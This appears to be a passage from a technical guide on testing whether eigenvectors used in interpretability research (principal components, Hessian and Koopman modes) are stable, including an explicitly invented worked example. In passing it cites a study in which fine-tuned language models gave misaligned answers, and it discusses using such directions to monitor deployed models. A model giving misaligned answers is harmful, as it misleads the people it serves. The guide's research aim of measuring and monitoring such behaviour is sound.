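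If one cause is much stronger than the others, the constraint that components be perpendicular mainly affects the later components. If formality has a variance of 9 and technical detail stays at 1, PC1 is within 3 degrees of the formality direction, but PC2 has to be perpendicular to PC1 and is 33 degrees from the technical detail direction. This is a reason to trust a name for PC1 more than one for PC3, even when both have large eigengaps.

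A single cause can also spread over several components. Monahan and colleagues analyse a model of a wind jet whose strength and position vary independently. Changes in strength alone produce one component, with a single peak, while changes in position alone produce two, one with opposite signs on the two sides of the jet and one with three bands of alternating sign. The single peak and the three bands are not perpendicular, so when strength and position both vary, the second component can be a mixture of these two patterns. The scores on the first component also depend on the product of strength and position.

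### Perpendicular in which units?

PCA also needs a definition of length and angle, and by default it uses the one that comes with the coordinates. If a matrix T changes every activation h into Th, the covariance becomes

TΣTᵀ

If the data is rotated, the eigenvectors rotate with it. If some coordinates are stretched more than others, the new eigenvectors generally do not correspond to the old ones.

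Suppose that in the formality example c₁ lies along the first axis, and we measure the second coordinate in units a third as large, which triples its values. The eigenvalues are now about 7.0 and 1.0, so the gap is again large. Converted back into the old units, PC1 is 56 degrees from c₁ instead of 30, and only 4 degrees from c₂, so an analyst would now name it "technical detail".

Such a change of units can occur within the network's own weights without affecting its output. An attention head computes a value vector for each token, then multiplies a weighted average of these vectors by an output matrix. Multiplying every value vector by an invertible matrix T and the output matrix by T⁻¹ leaves the head's output unchanged, but can completely change the principal components of the value vectors. The residual stream allows less freedom because many language models divide each activation by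 its length before a layer uses it, so stretching some coordinates would affect the output. An analyst can still change the principal components there by standardising the coordinates.

Hessian eigenvectors depend on the choice of parameters in the same way. Take a network with two weights that multiplies a positive input x by w₁, applies a ReLU (which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero), and multiplies the result by w₂. For positive weights the output is w₁w₂x. If the only training example has x = 1 and a target of 1, and the loss is half the squared error, the Hessian at any solution with w₁w₂ = 1 is

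H = ggᵀ, with g = (w₂, w₁)

At w₁ = w₂ = 1, the top eigenvector changes both weights equally and has an eigenvalue of 2. At w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 1/3, the network computes the same function, but the eigenvalue is 9.1 and the eigenvector is almost entirely a change in w₂. The other eigenvalue is zero in both cases, so both eigenvectors are well determined. In 2017, Dinh and colleagues showed that this kind of rescaling can make the curvature at a minimum arbitrarily large without changing the network's function. It can also change the eigenvectors of a gradient kernel.

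Gradient descent depends on the usual coordinates, so a Hessian eigenvector in those coordinates can correctly explain why training oscillates. It is less suited to describing what the trained network computes, because networks that compute the same function can have different Hessian eigenvectors. For climate data, Monahan and colleagues point to methods that define length by a physically conserved quantity. Under certain approximations, these methods give components that closely match the system's dynamics, but interpretability researchers have no equally obvious quantity to use.

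### Variance and use

Activation statistics from one layer alone cannot show which directions a network uses. Two networks can have the same weights up to that layer and different weights after it. On any input, their activations in that layer are identical, and so are the covariance and every other statistic of those activations. Yet the later layers of one network might use only a direction v₁, and those of the other only v₂.

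Training data contain many regularities that a network never uses, and these can carry over into its activations. The network can also create unused variation itself. Suppose ten hidden units together approximate x², and the next layer outputs only one weighted sum of them, wᵀh. The activations may vary in many other directions, so PCA need not rank w first. Gradients would identify w, because the gradient of the output with respect to h is w for every input. The average outer product of the gradient with itself is therefore wwᵀ, whose only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is w.

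One reply from researchers who work with activations is that a layer's activations contain everything later layers receive from it, and that in a network trained to perform well, much of the variance should reflect information the network needs. This makes high-variance directions a sensible place to start, though it doesn't guarantee that the network uses any particular one.

Steering and ablation can test whether the network uses a direction. These tests use information about the later layers, as the original argument requires. But they are often too coarse to single out one direction, as the steering tests with the Assistant persona showed.

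A third reply is that an analyst may not need the network's own features. If a network represents colour and shape separately, an analysis might instead return "red square", "red circle", "blue square" and "blue circle". These could be good enough for monitoring whether the network has detected a red square, but they would be less convenient for changing how the network uses colour.

### Treating depth as time

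Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, look for a quantity that belongs to the model and not to the method of analysis. They treat the layers of a language model as successive moments in time. The state x is the residual-stream activation at one token, and the input u is what attention adds to it. From each state they compute a list Ψ(x) of N numbers, some of them nonlinear functions of x, and use least squares to fit

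Ψ(next state) ≈ AΨ(x) + Bu

The eigenvectors of A are called Koopman modes. A mode grows from layer to layer if the absolute value of its eigenvalue is above 1, and shrinks if it is below 1.

This approach avoids two of the problems above. If we replace Ψ with TΨ for an invertible matrix T, A becomes TAT⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues, so the eigenvalues do not depend on the choice of units. Because A is not symmetric, its eigenvectors need not be perpendicular.

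Assuming that Ψ captures the dynamics exactly, Dhor and Chen prove that the error in the eigenvalues shrinks as M^(−1/2), where M is the number of samples. Four times as much data therefore halves the error, and they prove that no method can achieve a faster rate. Weyl's inequality does not apply to a non-symmetric matrix, but if the estimate of A has an error E, every estimated eigenvalue lies within

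κ‖E‖

of some true one. Here κ is the condition number of the matrix of eigenvectors. It is 1 if they are perpendicular unit vectors, and grows as they become more nearly parallel. Pairing the estimated and true eigenvalues one to one costs an extra factor of 2N − 1, but it requires no eigengap.

The guarantee for the eigenvectors requires a gap between the eigenvalues of A. Its error bound is 4κ²‖E‖/Δ, where Δ is the smallest distance between two eigenvalues. For GPT-2 small, Δ was about 0.003. With that gap, Dhor and Chen roughly estimate that the eigenvalue guarantee would require about 10 million samples and the eigenvector guarantee about 6 × 10¹⁶.

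They also prove that the modes and the principal components of Ψ(x) can be the same directions only if A is normal, meaning that it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. Principal components are perpendicular, so if they were all eigenvectors of A, A would be normal. The condition numbers were 79 for GPT-2 small, 38 for Gemma-2-2B and 495 for Qwen3-8B-Base, so none of the fitted matrices was close to normal.

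Climate scientists have known a similar result since 1984. Monahan and colleagues explain that a normal matrix is not enough, because the noise driving the system must also have no spatial structure. In their example, the leading component of sea surface temperature looks like a mature El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, but the disturbances that grow into an El Niño look very different.

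Dhor and Chen's theorem implies only that at least one principal component is not a mode, though they interpret it more broadly, as a separation between directions that carry variance and directions that carry information from layer to layer. They also give a family of two-by-two matrices in which the angle between the second principal component and the nearest mode approaches 90 degrees. But in the same family, the first principal component, which people are most likely to name, lines up more and more closely with both modes.

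### What the experiments found

To test the convergence rate, Dhor and Chen fitted A on two separate halves of the data and compared the eigenvalues. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the largest difference shrank as M^(−0.51), close to the predicted rate. It shrank more slowly for Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 small, with exponents of −0.33 and −0.29. At the GPT-2 rate, four times as much data reduces the difference by a factor of 1.5 instead of the predicted 2. Even for Qwen, the median difference shrank more slowly than the largest, with an exponent of −0.34.

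One eigenvalue seems to reflect how much activations grow in length from layer to layer. When Dhor and Chen added the logarithm of this length to Ψ, the largest eigenvalues implied growth of 14%, 11% and 29% per layer in GPT-2 small, Gemma and Qwen, compared with measured growth of 11%, 8% and 33%.

The modes were less useful for explaining behaviour. When GPT-2 small reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", it prefers "Mary" as the next word. Dhor and Chen removed directions from the activations at layer 9 and measured how much of this preference disappeared:

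| Directions removed | Koopman modes | Principal components |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25% | 60% |
| 32 | 41% | 67% |

Random directions never removed more than 7%. So although variance does not prove use, the high-variance directions here had the larger effect on behaviour.

PCA's advantage shrank as the distance between layers grew. Dhor and Chen predicted the activation at a later layer using either modes or the same number of principal components. They scored the error on a scale from 0 for the best possible set of directions to 1 for a random set. The principal components' error was lower than the modes' by 0.48 one layer later but by only 0.12 nine layers later, and the modes never did better than the principal components.

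Dhor and Chen selected the 16 modes that contributed most to the preferred name, then repeated the selection on new samples. The selection was not reproducible, as the median agreement between the resulting subspaces was only 0.29. Yet removing the selected modes had a much larger effect than removing random directions, so these modes did affect the model.

A simple case shows how a direction can be unstable and still matter. Suppose two perpendicular directions v₁ and v₂ have equal variance, and the next layer computes

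(v₁ᵀh)² + (v₂ᵀh)²

PCA then returns arbitrary axes in their plane, but removing any single direction in the plane halves the average output. An ablation would therefore correctly show that a PCA axis matters, but not that it matters more than other directions in the plane.

Two of Dhor and Chen's other tests failed. They had proposed calling two models different if their eigenvalues differed by more than the eigenvalues computed from two halves of one model's data. This rule separated all 36 pairs from different model families, but it also separated all 9 pairs of Pythia-160M models that differed only in random seed. The pairs that differed only in seed did tend to be closer than the pairs from different families. Dhor and Chen attribute the failure to fitting Ψ separately for each model, which introduces a mismatch that more data cannot remove.

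The other failure concerned sparse autoencoders. Dhor and Chen argue that the features these find vary between training runs because nothing in their training makes one layer's features predict the next layer's. They had registered a prediction that, in at least 80% of 75 comparisons, a selection of these features would predict the next layer's less accurately than random directions would, and random directions less accurately than their own Ψ. This order held in only 49%. The result depended on how they selected the features. The typical prediction error was about twice that of Ψ with the most frequently active features, but 30% lower than that of Ψ with the highest-variance ones.

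The eigenvalues also depend on a modelling choice. Dhor and Chen treat what attention adds as an outside input, although attention computes it partly from the current activation. When they removed the part of this input that the current activation could predict, and then computed the eigenvalues, the eigenvalues moved 5 to 9 times as far as they did between two halves of the data. They consider this modelling choice the most important unresolved question about their method, and more samples would not settle it.

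## Which stability checks should an interpretability paper report?

A paper that interprets an eigen-direction should report the eigenvalues on both sides of it, with their errors, and the angle between the versions of the direction computed from two separate sets of prompts. If the direction is one of a group of eigenvectors with close eigenvalues, the paper should also test other directions from that group. These recommendations are based on what each check can and can't detect, because the field has no established standard. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism, and a third that showed both were partly right. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) includes stability among five proposed dimensions for judging interpretability claims and describes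 the field's standards as still evolving.

### An invented analysis

The following analysis is invented. A researcher collects a small language model's responses to 1,000 unrelated prompts, averages the activations over each response, and computes the covariance matrix of the 64 coordinates. The first three eigenvalues are 12, 5.1 and 4.9. The other 61 fall gradually from 1 to about 0.4, as they would if the remaining directions contained only noise with a variance of 0.64. The researcher wants to name the first three components.

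The paper should print these eigenvalues, including several past the last component it interprets. This takes almost no effort and shows whether there is a gap after that component. For roughly Gaussian data, the standard errors are 0.54 for the first eigenvalue, 0.23 for the second and 0.22 for the third, so PCs 2 and 3 belong in one group under North's rule. If both true eigenvalues were 5, about 82% of samples would show a gap larger than the observed 0.2, so the data give no reason to think the two eigenvalues differ.

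It can be harder to tell where the noise begins. *Bias-Corrected Multiplier Bootstrap Inference for Spectral Edges of Large Covariance Matrices* (Ding, Hu and Xie, 2026) gives a confidence interval for the upper edge of the bulk, which an analyst can use as a cutoff. *Tracy-Widom, Gaussian, and Bootstrap* (Dörnemann and Lopes, 2025) presents a test of whether the top eigenvalue has separated from the bulk. The test compares the gap between the first two sample eigenvalues with the gap that noise would produce. Both methods separate signal from noise, but neither is meant to show that two strong components are distinct from each other.

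A paper should also report the error in the matrix divided by the gap on each side of the group. Researchers can estimate the error from the difference between the matrices of two halves of the data, as Huang did, or with the bootstrap method from *Bootstrapping the Operator Norm in High Dimensions* (2019). In the invented analysis, the error ‖E‖ is about 1. PC1 has a ratio of 1/6.9, or 0.14. PC2 has the same ratio on its upper side but 5 on its lower side. For the plane of PCs 2 and 3, the ratios are 0.14 above and 0.26 below.

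The Davis–Kahan bound guarantees that a single eigenvector is within 30 degrees of the true one when the ratio is at most 0.25, but a higher ratio doesn't prove instability. The first-order formula, using the couplings expected from sampling, gives typical errors of about 4.5 degrees for PC1 and 6 degrees for the plane. A paper that uses an iterative solver should also report the residual divided by the gap, which bounds the solver's contribution to the error.

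### Splitting the prompts in half

A split-half check tests whether the directions themselves are stable. The researcher randomly splits the prompts in half, computes eigenvectors from each half, and measures the principal angles between the two top-K subspaces for several values of K. *Determining number of factors under stability considerations* (Lee and Chen, 2024) averages the sine of the largest angle over ten random splits. In its simulations with four true components, this average was close to 0 at K = 4 and close to 1 for every larger K. Some smaller values of K were also unstable because they separated equally strong components.

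The invented analysis should give roughly these averages:

| K | Largest angle between halves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9° | PC1 has a large gap |
| 2 | over 40° | the cut separates PC2 from PC3 |
| 3 | 13° | the cut falls in a large gap |
| 4 | over 80° | the fourth direction is noise |

When the errors are small, the angle between the directions estimated from the two halves is about twice the error of the full-sample estimate. Each half's estimate has √2 times the error of the full-sample estimate, and comparing two noisy estimates multiplies that by another √2.

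The split-half check takes little computation if the researcher has saved the activations. It takes more for a Hessian but can still be practical. Computing the top eigenvectors for Vigna and Bontemps's 23.6-million-parameter classifier took 126 seconds with 128 images and 261 seconds with 512, on an ordinary processor. The check can't detect an error that both halves share, such as a badly chosen list of roles or a few extreme coordinates.

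When responses are split at random, all responses to one prompt belong in the same half, as do all tokens of one text. Otherwise, the same prompt or text can affect both halves. Suppose the 1,000 responses in the invented analysis came from 100 prompts, with ten responses each, and scores within a prompt correlated at 0.7. They would be equivalent to about 185 independent responses, and PC1's typical error would be more than 10 degrees instead of 4.5. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* similarly treats each prompt, with all its responses, as one unit in its statistical tests.

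Choosing K after looking at the agreement can also inflate it. If a researcher tries twenty values of K and reports only the best one, some of the agreement is due to luck. It is better to choose K from theory or on one set of prompts, then measure the agreement on new ones. Plotting the result for every K lets readers see whether the chosen value sits at a clear drop in the angle or is only slightly better than many others.

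Lee and Chen's analysis of mutations in the p53 protein shows that the choice of K, the number of components, can greatly affect stability. They drew 100 samples from a large dataset, chose K separately in each, and compared the resulting subspaces. Three older criteria always chose ten components, the largest number allowed, and the sine of the largest angle between subspaces averaged 0.92. Lee and Chen's stability criteria usually chose two, and the average was 0.10. The true number of components is unknown, so the other eight may well contain some real signal, but these samples can't identify them reliably.

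### Bootstrapping

A bootstrap draws n inputs with replacement from the original n, recomputes the eigenvectors, and repeats this hundreds of times. It keeps the full sample size, so when there are few dimensions, its angles estimate the sampling error without the factor of 2. If there are several responses per prompt, the researcher must draw whole prompts. *Fast, Exact Bootstrap Principal Component Analysis for p>1 million* (2014) shows that the calculation is feasible even for very wide tables. Every bootstrap sample lies in the space spanned by the original inputs, so the repeated work can use n-by-n tables.

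Researchers disagree about whether to rotate the bootstrap components into alignment with the original ones before comparing them. Some favor alignment because rotations within the leading components leave the subspace unchanged. *Fast, Exact Bootstrap Principal Component Analysis for p>1 million* argues against it because these rotations are part of the real uncertainty about individual components. The choice should depend on what the interpretability paper claims. If it describes only the plane of PCs 2 and 3, it can compare projectors, which need no alignment. A paper that interprets PC2 on its own must leave the rotation in, since removing it would make PC2 look more stable than it is.

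The bootstrap also treats the observed gap as the true one, although noise tends to widen small gaps. If PCs 2 and 3 both had a true eigenvalue of 5, the observed gap would average about 0.4, and bootstrapping that sample would make the two vectors look better separated than they are. *Rates of Bootstrap Approximation for Eigenvalues in High-Dimensional PCA* (2021) notes that tied eigenvalues are a known problem for the bootstrap even in low dimensions, and that statisticians have proposed several remedies.

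The bootstrap has a more serious problem in high dimensions. In *The bootstrap, covariance matrices and PCA in moderate and high-dimensions*, El Karoui and Purdom (2016) simulated 1,000 Gaussian inputs whose true eigenvalues were all 1. With 100 coordinates, the bootstrap estimate of the top sample eigenvalue's variance was four times the true value, and with 500 coordinates it was up to 60 times the true value. The bootstrap's estimate of the bias was also wrong, and could be too high or too low depending on the true eigenvalue. The bootstrap worked well only when the leading eigenvalues were very large and far from the rest.

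A bootstrap can't correct a wrong eigenvector. In the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, PC1 was about 61 degrees from the true direction. Bootstrap samples reuse the same inputs and much of the same noise, so their eigenvectors scatter around this wrong direction, and averaging them doesn't bring it closer to the true one. The two halves of a split have independent noise, and their top eigenvectors would be about 89 degrees apart. The split-half check exaggerates the full sample's error here, but it clearly shows that PC1 is unreliable.

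### Matching eigenvectors one by one

Two analyses can find the same eigenvectors in a different order. A researcher can detect this by comparing the same-rank cosines between the two halves with the matched cosines. If PCs 2 and 3 have swapped places, their same-rank cosines are 0 and their matched cosines are 1.

If the average matched and same-rank cosines are both low but the subspace overlap is high, the vectors have probably mixed. But a high matched cosine doesn't rule out mixing, because the pairing picks the best of several candidates. If we rotate two axes by a random angle within their plane, the average matched cosine is 0.90 and the average same-rank cosine is 0.64. The invented analysis would give about 0.88 and 0.65 for PCs 2 and 3. A reader who saw only these two numbers might conclude that the components are stable but sometimes swap, even though their directions within the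 plane are nearly random.

A rough calculation gives an expected matched cosine of about 0.5 by chance for nine axes in a shared nine-dimensional subspace. Vigna and Bontemps found 0.518 between the eigenvectors from 64 and 512 images. Chance would give a somewhat lower value in their case because the two subspaces overlapped only partly, but 0.518 is still weak evidence that 64 images can recover any single eigenvector. Reporting the cosines between all pairs of eigenvectors, at least for small K, lets readers see whether eigenvectors have swapped places or mixed together.

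### How much overlap should one expect by chance?

The chance level for overlap is easy to derive. Let P be the projector onto a fixed K-dimensional subspace of d dimensions, and let R be the projector onto a random one. No direction is special for R, so its average is a multiple of the identity, and because its trace is K, that average is (K/d)I. The average overlap is therefore

(1/K) trace(P · (K/d)I) = K/d

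In *Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods*, Fernandez, Schneider and colleagues (2025) recommend overlap partly because some other measures take almost the same value for nearly all pairs of random subspaces, which makes them harder to interpret.

In the invented analysis, the chance overlap for a plane is 2/64 = 0.03, and the planes from the two halves overlap by about 0.95. The persona subspaces in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* overlapped by 0.513, which means they were typically about 45 degrees apart. That overlap was still about 650 times the chance level, because chance was only 4/5,120, or 0.0008. An overlap hundreds of times the chance level therefore doesn't show that two subspaces are nearly the same.

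Raw angles can make related subspaces look unrelated. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports that random low-dimensional subspaces of a language model's activation space, which has about 4,000 dimensions, had an average principal angle of 88.7 degrees. In so many dimensions, an angle of 80 degrees can be far smaller than chance would produce, even though it is close to perpendicular. *Multi-faceted Neuroimaging Data Integration via Analysis of Subspaces* (2024) therefore compares each angle with a low percentile of the angles that random directions would give.

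K/d also assumes that all directions are equally likely, which is unrealistic for activations. Two unrelated analyses of the same layer will both tend to find its high-variance directions. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (2026) deals with this by drawing 1,000 random subspaces from the covariance of the data itself. For single directions drawn this way, the average squared cosine is roughly

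trace(Σ²) / (trace Σ)²

In the invented analysis, this value is about 0.06, compared with 1/64 (about 0.016) for uniformly random directions. If a few extreme activations put 99% of the variance in PC1, the value would be about 0.98, and nearly any two analyses of that layer would seem to agree.

### Comparing the data with a null model

Parallel analysis, which Horn proposed in 1965, tests whether a component is stronger than expected if the coordinates were unrelated. *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (Dobriban, 2017) analyses a version in which the researcher shuffles the values within each column of the table separately. This keeps each coordinate's variance but breaks its relation to the others. After several shuffles, the researcher compares the first singular value of the real table with a high percentile of the first singular values of the shuffled tables. If the real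 table's value is larger, the researcher keeps the component and tests the next, stopping at the first that fails.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) shows why comparing eigenvalues with those from shuffled data is better than using a fixed cutoff. It looks for common factors in AI models' scores on six benchmarks. The second eigenvalue was 1.49, so the popular rule of keeping eigenvalues above 1 would have retained it. But the second eigenvalue was above 1.92 in 5% of shuffled tables, so 1.49 is no evidence of a second factor.

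In the invented analysis, the cutoff would be about 1.5 if the coordinates have similar variances. At that cutoff, PCs 1 to 3 pass and PC4 fails. PCs 2 and 3 pass even though neither can be labelled individually, because the test compares each component with noise, not with its neighbour.

The cutoff of 1.5 is also too strict. The noise in this dataset produces eigenvalues only up to about 1, but shuffling spreads the variance of the three large components over all the coordinates, which raises the cutoff. A real component with an eigenvalue of 1.3 would fail. Dobriban proved that, under certain conditions, parallel analysis finds the large components but misses smaller ones. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) calls this shadowing and points to a later version of the method that removes the strong components first. Parallel analysis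 can also overestimate the number of components, which accounted for about 65% of its errors in one comparison, according to *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017).

When tokens come from the same text, shuffling every value separately also removes the similarity between neighbouring tokens. That similarity raises the eigenvalues of noise, so removing it makes the cutoff too low. Shuffling whole blocks of tokens together would preserve the similarity. PC1 will also pass easily if several coordinates have extreme activations at the same few tokens, even though it only marks those tokens.

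The method needs a table of data, so it doesn't apply directly to a Hessian. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists null models that cover more cases, including networks with random weights, randomly rotated representations and shuffled labels. Each tests a different claim. Comparison with a random-weight network tests whether training created a direction. In the modular-addition network, this comparison showed that one of the two blocks of kernel eigenvectors existed before training. Shuffling the labels tests whether a match between a component and a concept could be due to chance.

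### Changing the seed, the prompts and the preprocessing

A direction can do very well on all the checks so far and still depend on one arbitrary choice. Noël's directions for recognizing a test, for example, were almost identical across tasks but changed greatly with the wording. A paper should repeat its analysis with at least one other prompt set, written independently if possible, and after changing any preprocessing step that a reasonable colleague might have chosen differently. For activations, useful variations are excluding the first token, removing tokens with extreme norms, and changing the layer by one or two. These repeats use the same code but may need new responses from the model.

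Repeating the analysis over training seeds takes much more compute, and is impossible for anyone who studies a single released model. A paper on a single model should limit its claim to that model. A paper that compares several networks should use their scores for the same inputs. If the networks are checkpoints of a single run, the comparison should also include Liao and Kyrillidis's correction for the distance the parameters moved.

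K may also differ between repeats. *A Hierarchical Validity-Audit Framework for Neural Mass Models in Simulation-Based Inference* (2026), which studies models of brain activity, handles this with an overlap that allows subspaces of different dimensions L and L′:

2‖VᵀV′‖² / (L + L′)

This score equals the usual overlap when L = L′. A difference in dimension lowers it, so a plane that lies entirely inside a four-dimensional subspace scores 4/6 = 0.67. The paper reports the result for ten seeds, and for one set of features the average over the 45 pairs was 0.979. Those pairs come from only ten runs, so they aren't independent.

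### Testing other directions from the same eigenspace

Causal tests usually compare the chosen direction or subspace with a random one. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, removing the persona subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions changed nothing. This is strong evidence that the subspace matters, although removing it also eliminated the narrow behaviour the fine-tuning was supposed to teach.

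Vigna and Bontemps ran a similar control on weights. They took 20 steps at right angles to the top nine Hessian eigenvectors, and accuracy on every class changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. But the loss of a network with 23.6 million parameters is almost flat in most directions, so nearly any of the top nine would change accuracy more than this control did. A claim that one particular eigenvector trades accuracy on cats for accuracy on dogs requires comparing it with other directions in the span of the nine.

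Their published measurements allow a rough version of this test. Moving along the fourth eigenvector raises accuracy by 1.6 points per unit for cats and lowers it by 1.9 for dogs, a difference of 3.5. Moving along the first eigenvector raises it by 3.7 points per unit for cats and 2.0 for dogs, a difference of 1.7. If the effects are additive, a direction 26 degrees from the fourth eigenvector, towards the first, gives a difference of √(3.5² + 1.7²) = 3.9. The fourth eigenvector is therefore not the best direction for separating cats from dogs, even in this plane.

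In the invented analysis, the researcher would steer with PC2, PC3 and directions every 30 degrees around their plane, all at the same length. For small steps the effects add, so if PC2 raises a formality rating by 6 points and PC3 by 5, the strongest direction lies 40 degrees from PC2 toward PC3 and raises the rating by 7.8 points.

Some direction in the plane will always have the strongest effect on the measured behaviour unless the whole plane has no effect, so finding one doesn't show that the network uses it as a unit. The strongest direction also depends on which behaviour the researcher measured, and rating politeness instead of formality might lead to a different one. The researcher can call it "the formality direction in this plane" after confirming it on new prompts, but should not give that name to PC2. If all the directions seem to have equally strong effects, the rating may be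 too coarse to show the differences.

This check usually takes the most compute, since each direction needs a new set of responses. Testing six directions on 100 prompts, with five responses per prompt, requires 3,000 responses, not counting any random controls.

### The table a paper would print

For the invented analysis, a short table is enough:

| | PC1 | PC2 alone | PCs 2 and 3 as a plane | PC4 |
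|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue and standard error | 12 ± 0.5 | 5.1 ± 0.2 | 5.1 ± 0.2, 4.9 ± 0.2 | 1 |
| Error ÷ gap above | none above | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Error ÷ gap below | 0.14 | 5 | 0.26 | over 10 |
| Largest angle between halves | 9° | over 40° | 14° | over 80° |
| Above the shuffled-data cutoff of 1.5? | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Conclusion | may have a name | no name | name the plane only | leave out |

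The caption should give the number of independent prompts, the number of coordinates, how the researcher chose K, and what stayed together when they split the data. Here it would read: "1,000 prompts, one response each; 64 coordinates; K fixed in advance; ten random splits by prompt."

A paper can name PC1 because its direction is reproducible, but whether a particular name is right depends on the labels and causal tests. Separating PCs 2 and 3 would take far more data. If their true eigenvalues are 5.1 and 4.9, reducing the typical mixing between them to 6 degrees would take about 62,000 independent prompts. If the true eigenvalues are equal, no number of prompts would separate them.

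### Fixed thresholds and single scores

A fixed threshold makes papers easier to compare and prevents researchers from loosening it after seeing their results. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) proposes thresholds for a related problem, the reliability of scores for automatically written explanations of features. Researchers repeat the scoring, usually with new random draws, and check how consistent the scores are and how often the same features rank highest. That second rate should be at least twice the chance rate. The paper also provides a minimum reporting checklist.

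How large an angle is acceptable depends on how the eigen-direction will be used. A steering vector 30 degrees from the intended direction keeps 87% of its length along it, which may be enough. Ablating a direction that is 30 degrees off leaves a quarter of the variance along the intended one, which may be too much to support a claim that the model can no longer represent something. Lan and colleagues also warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. A reasonable compromise is to set a threshold that suits the purpose before the analysis, and to report the measured angle whether or not it meets that threshold. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* set 0.30 in advance as the highest acceptable overlap between persona and style, then found 0.182.

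Two proposals from 2026 summarize stability in a single number, but neither measures whether an eigenvector is reproducible. *A Unified Matrix-Spectral Framework for Stability and Interpretability in Deep Learning* (Katende, 2026) defines a Global Matrix Stability Index as the largest value that any of four quantities takes on any input: the norm of the outputs' derivatives with respect to the input, the norm of their derivatives with respect to the parameters, the square root of the eNTK's top eigenvalue, and the square root of the Hessian's top eigenvalue.

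A low index means that small changes to the input or parameters have limited effects on the outputs. The index does not include eigengaps, so a Hessian with top eigenvalues of 100 and 99 contributes as much as one with 100 and 1, although the eigenvectors of the first are much easier to rotate. Multiplying a network's outputs by 10 can also raise the index tenfold without rotating any eigenvector of the eNTK.

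*Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) measures whether the distances between inputs are consistent. The basic version splits the coordinates of a representation into two sets, computes the distance between every pair of inputs from each set, and correlates the two lists of distances. Other versions split the inputs or use task labels. The version that uses labels predicted how well linear steering worked across models, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.96. The version without labels had correlations of only 0.10 and 0.35 on the two real language tasks, neither statistically significant.

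Geometric stability can help in choosing a model to steer, but it doesn't show whether individual axes are stable, because distances stay the same when the axes rotate. For example, the distances between the months of the year around their circle could be almost perfectly consistent while PC1 and PC2 remained arbitrary. A high score would support interpreting the circle but not naming either axis.

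### A minimum set and a fuller one

A small paper with one model and limited computing could report four things:

- the eigenvalues, including at least three past the cut, with standard errors based on the number of independent prompts;
- split-half angles for several values of K, next to the chance level, with a note on how the researchers chose K;
- the same angles after one change of prompt wording and one change of preprocessing;
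- for an iterative solver, the residual divided by the gap.

Only the reworded prompts require new responses from the model. If a group of eigenvalues fails to separate, the paper can still describe the subspace spanned by their eigenvectors.

Claims that support a safety decision need more checks, such as when a company wants to use a direction to monitor a deployed model or to argue that it has removed a dangerous tendency. The researchers should fix K, the thresholds and the causal test before collecting the final data. They should add a null model, the full table of cosines, several independently written prompt sets, and steering or ablation with other directions from the same eigenspace. They should repeat the analysis on every version of the model that the decision covers, because fine-tuning can rotate a direction even when its label still seems to fit. Another team should be able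 to rerun everything from the published prompts and code.

Researchers who use an eigen-direction as a monitor should also report how many dangerous cases it misses and how many harmless ones it flags, on prompts they did not use to find the direction. Eigenvectors of a matrix computed without labels can be stable yet unrelated to the behaviour being monitored.
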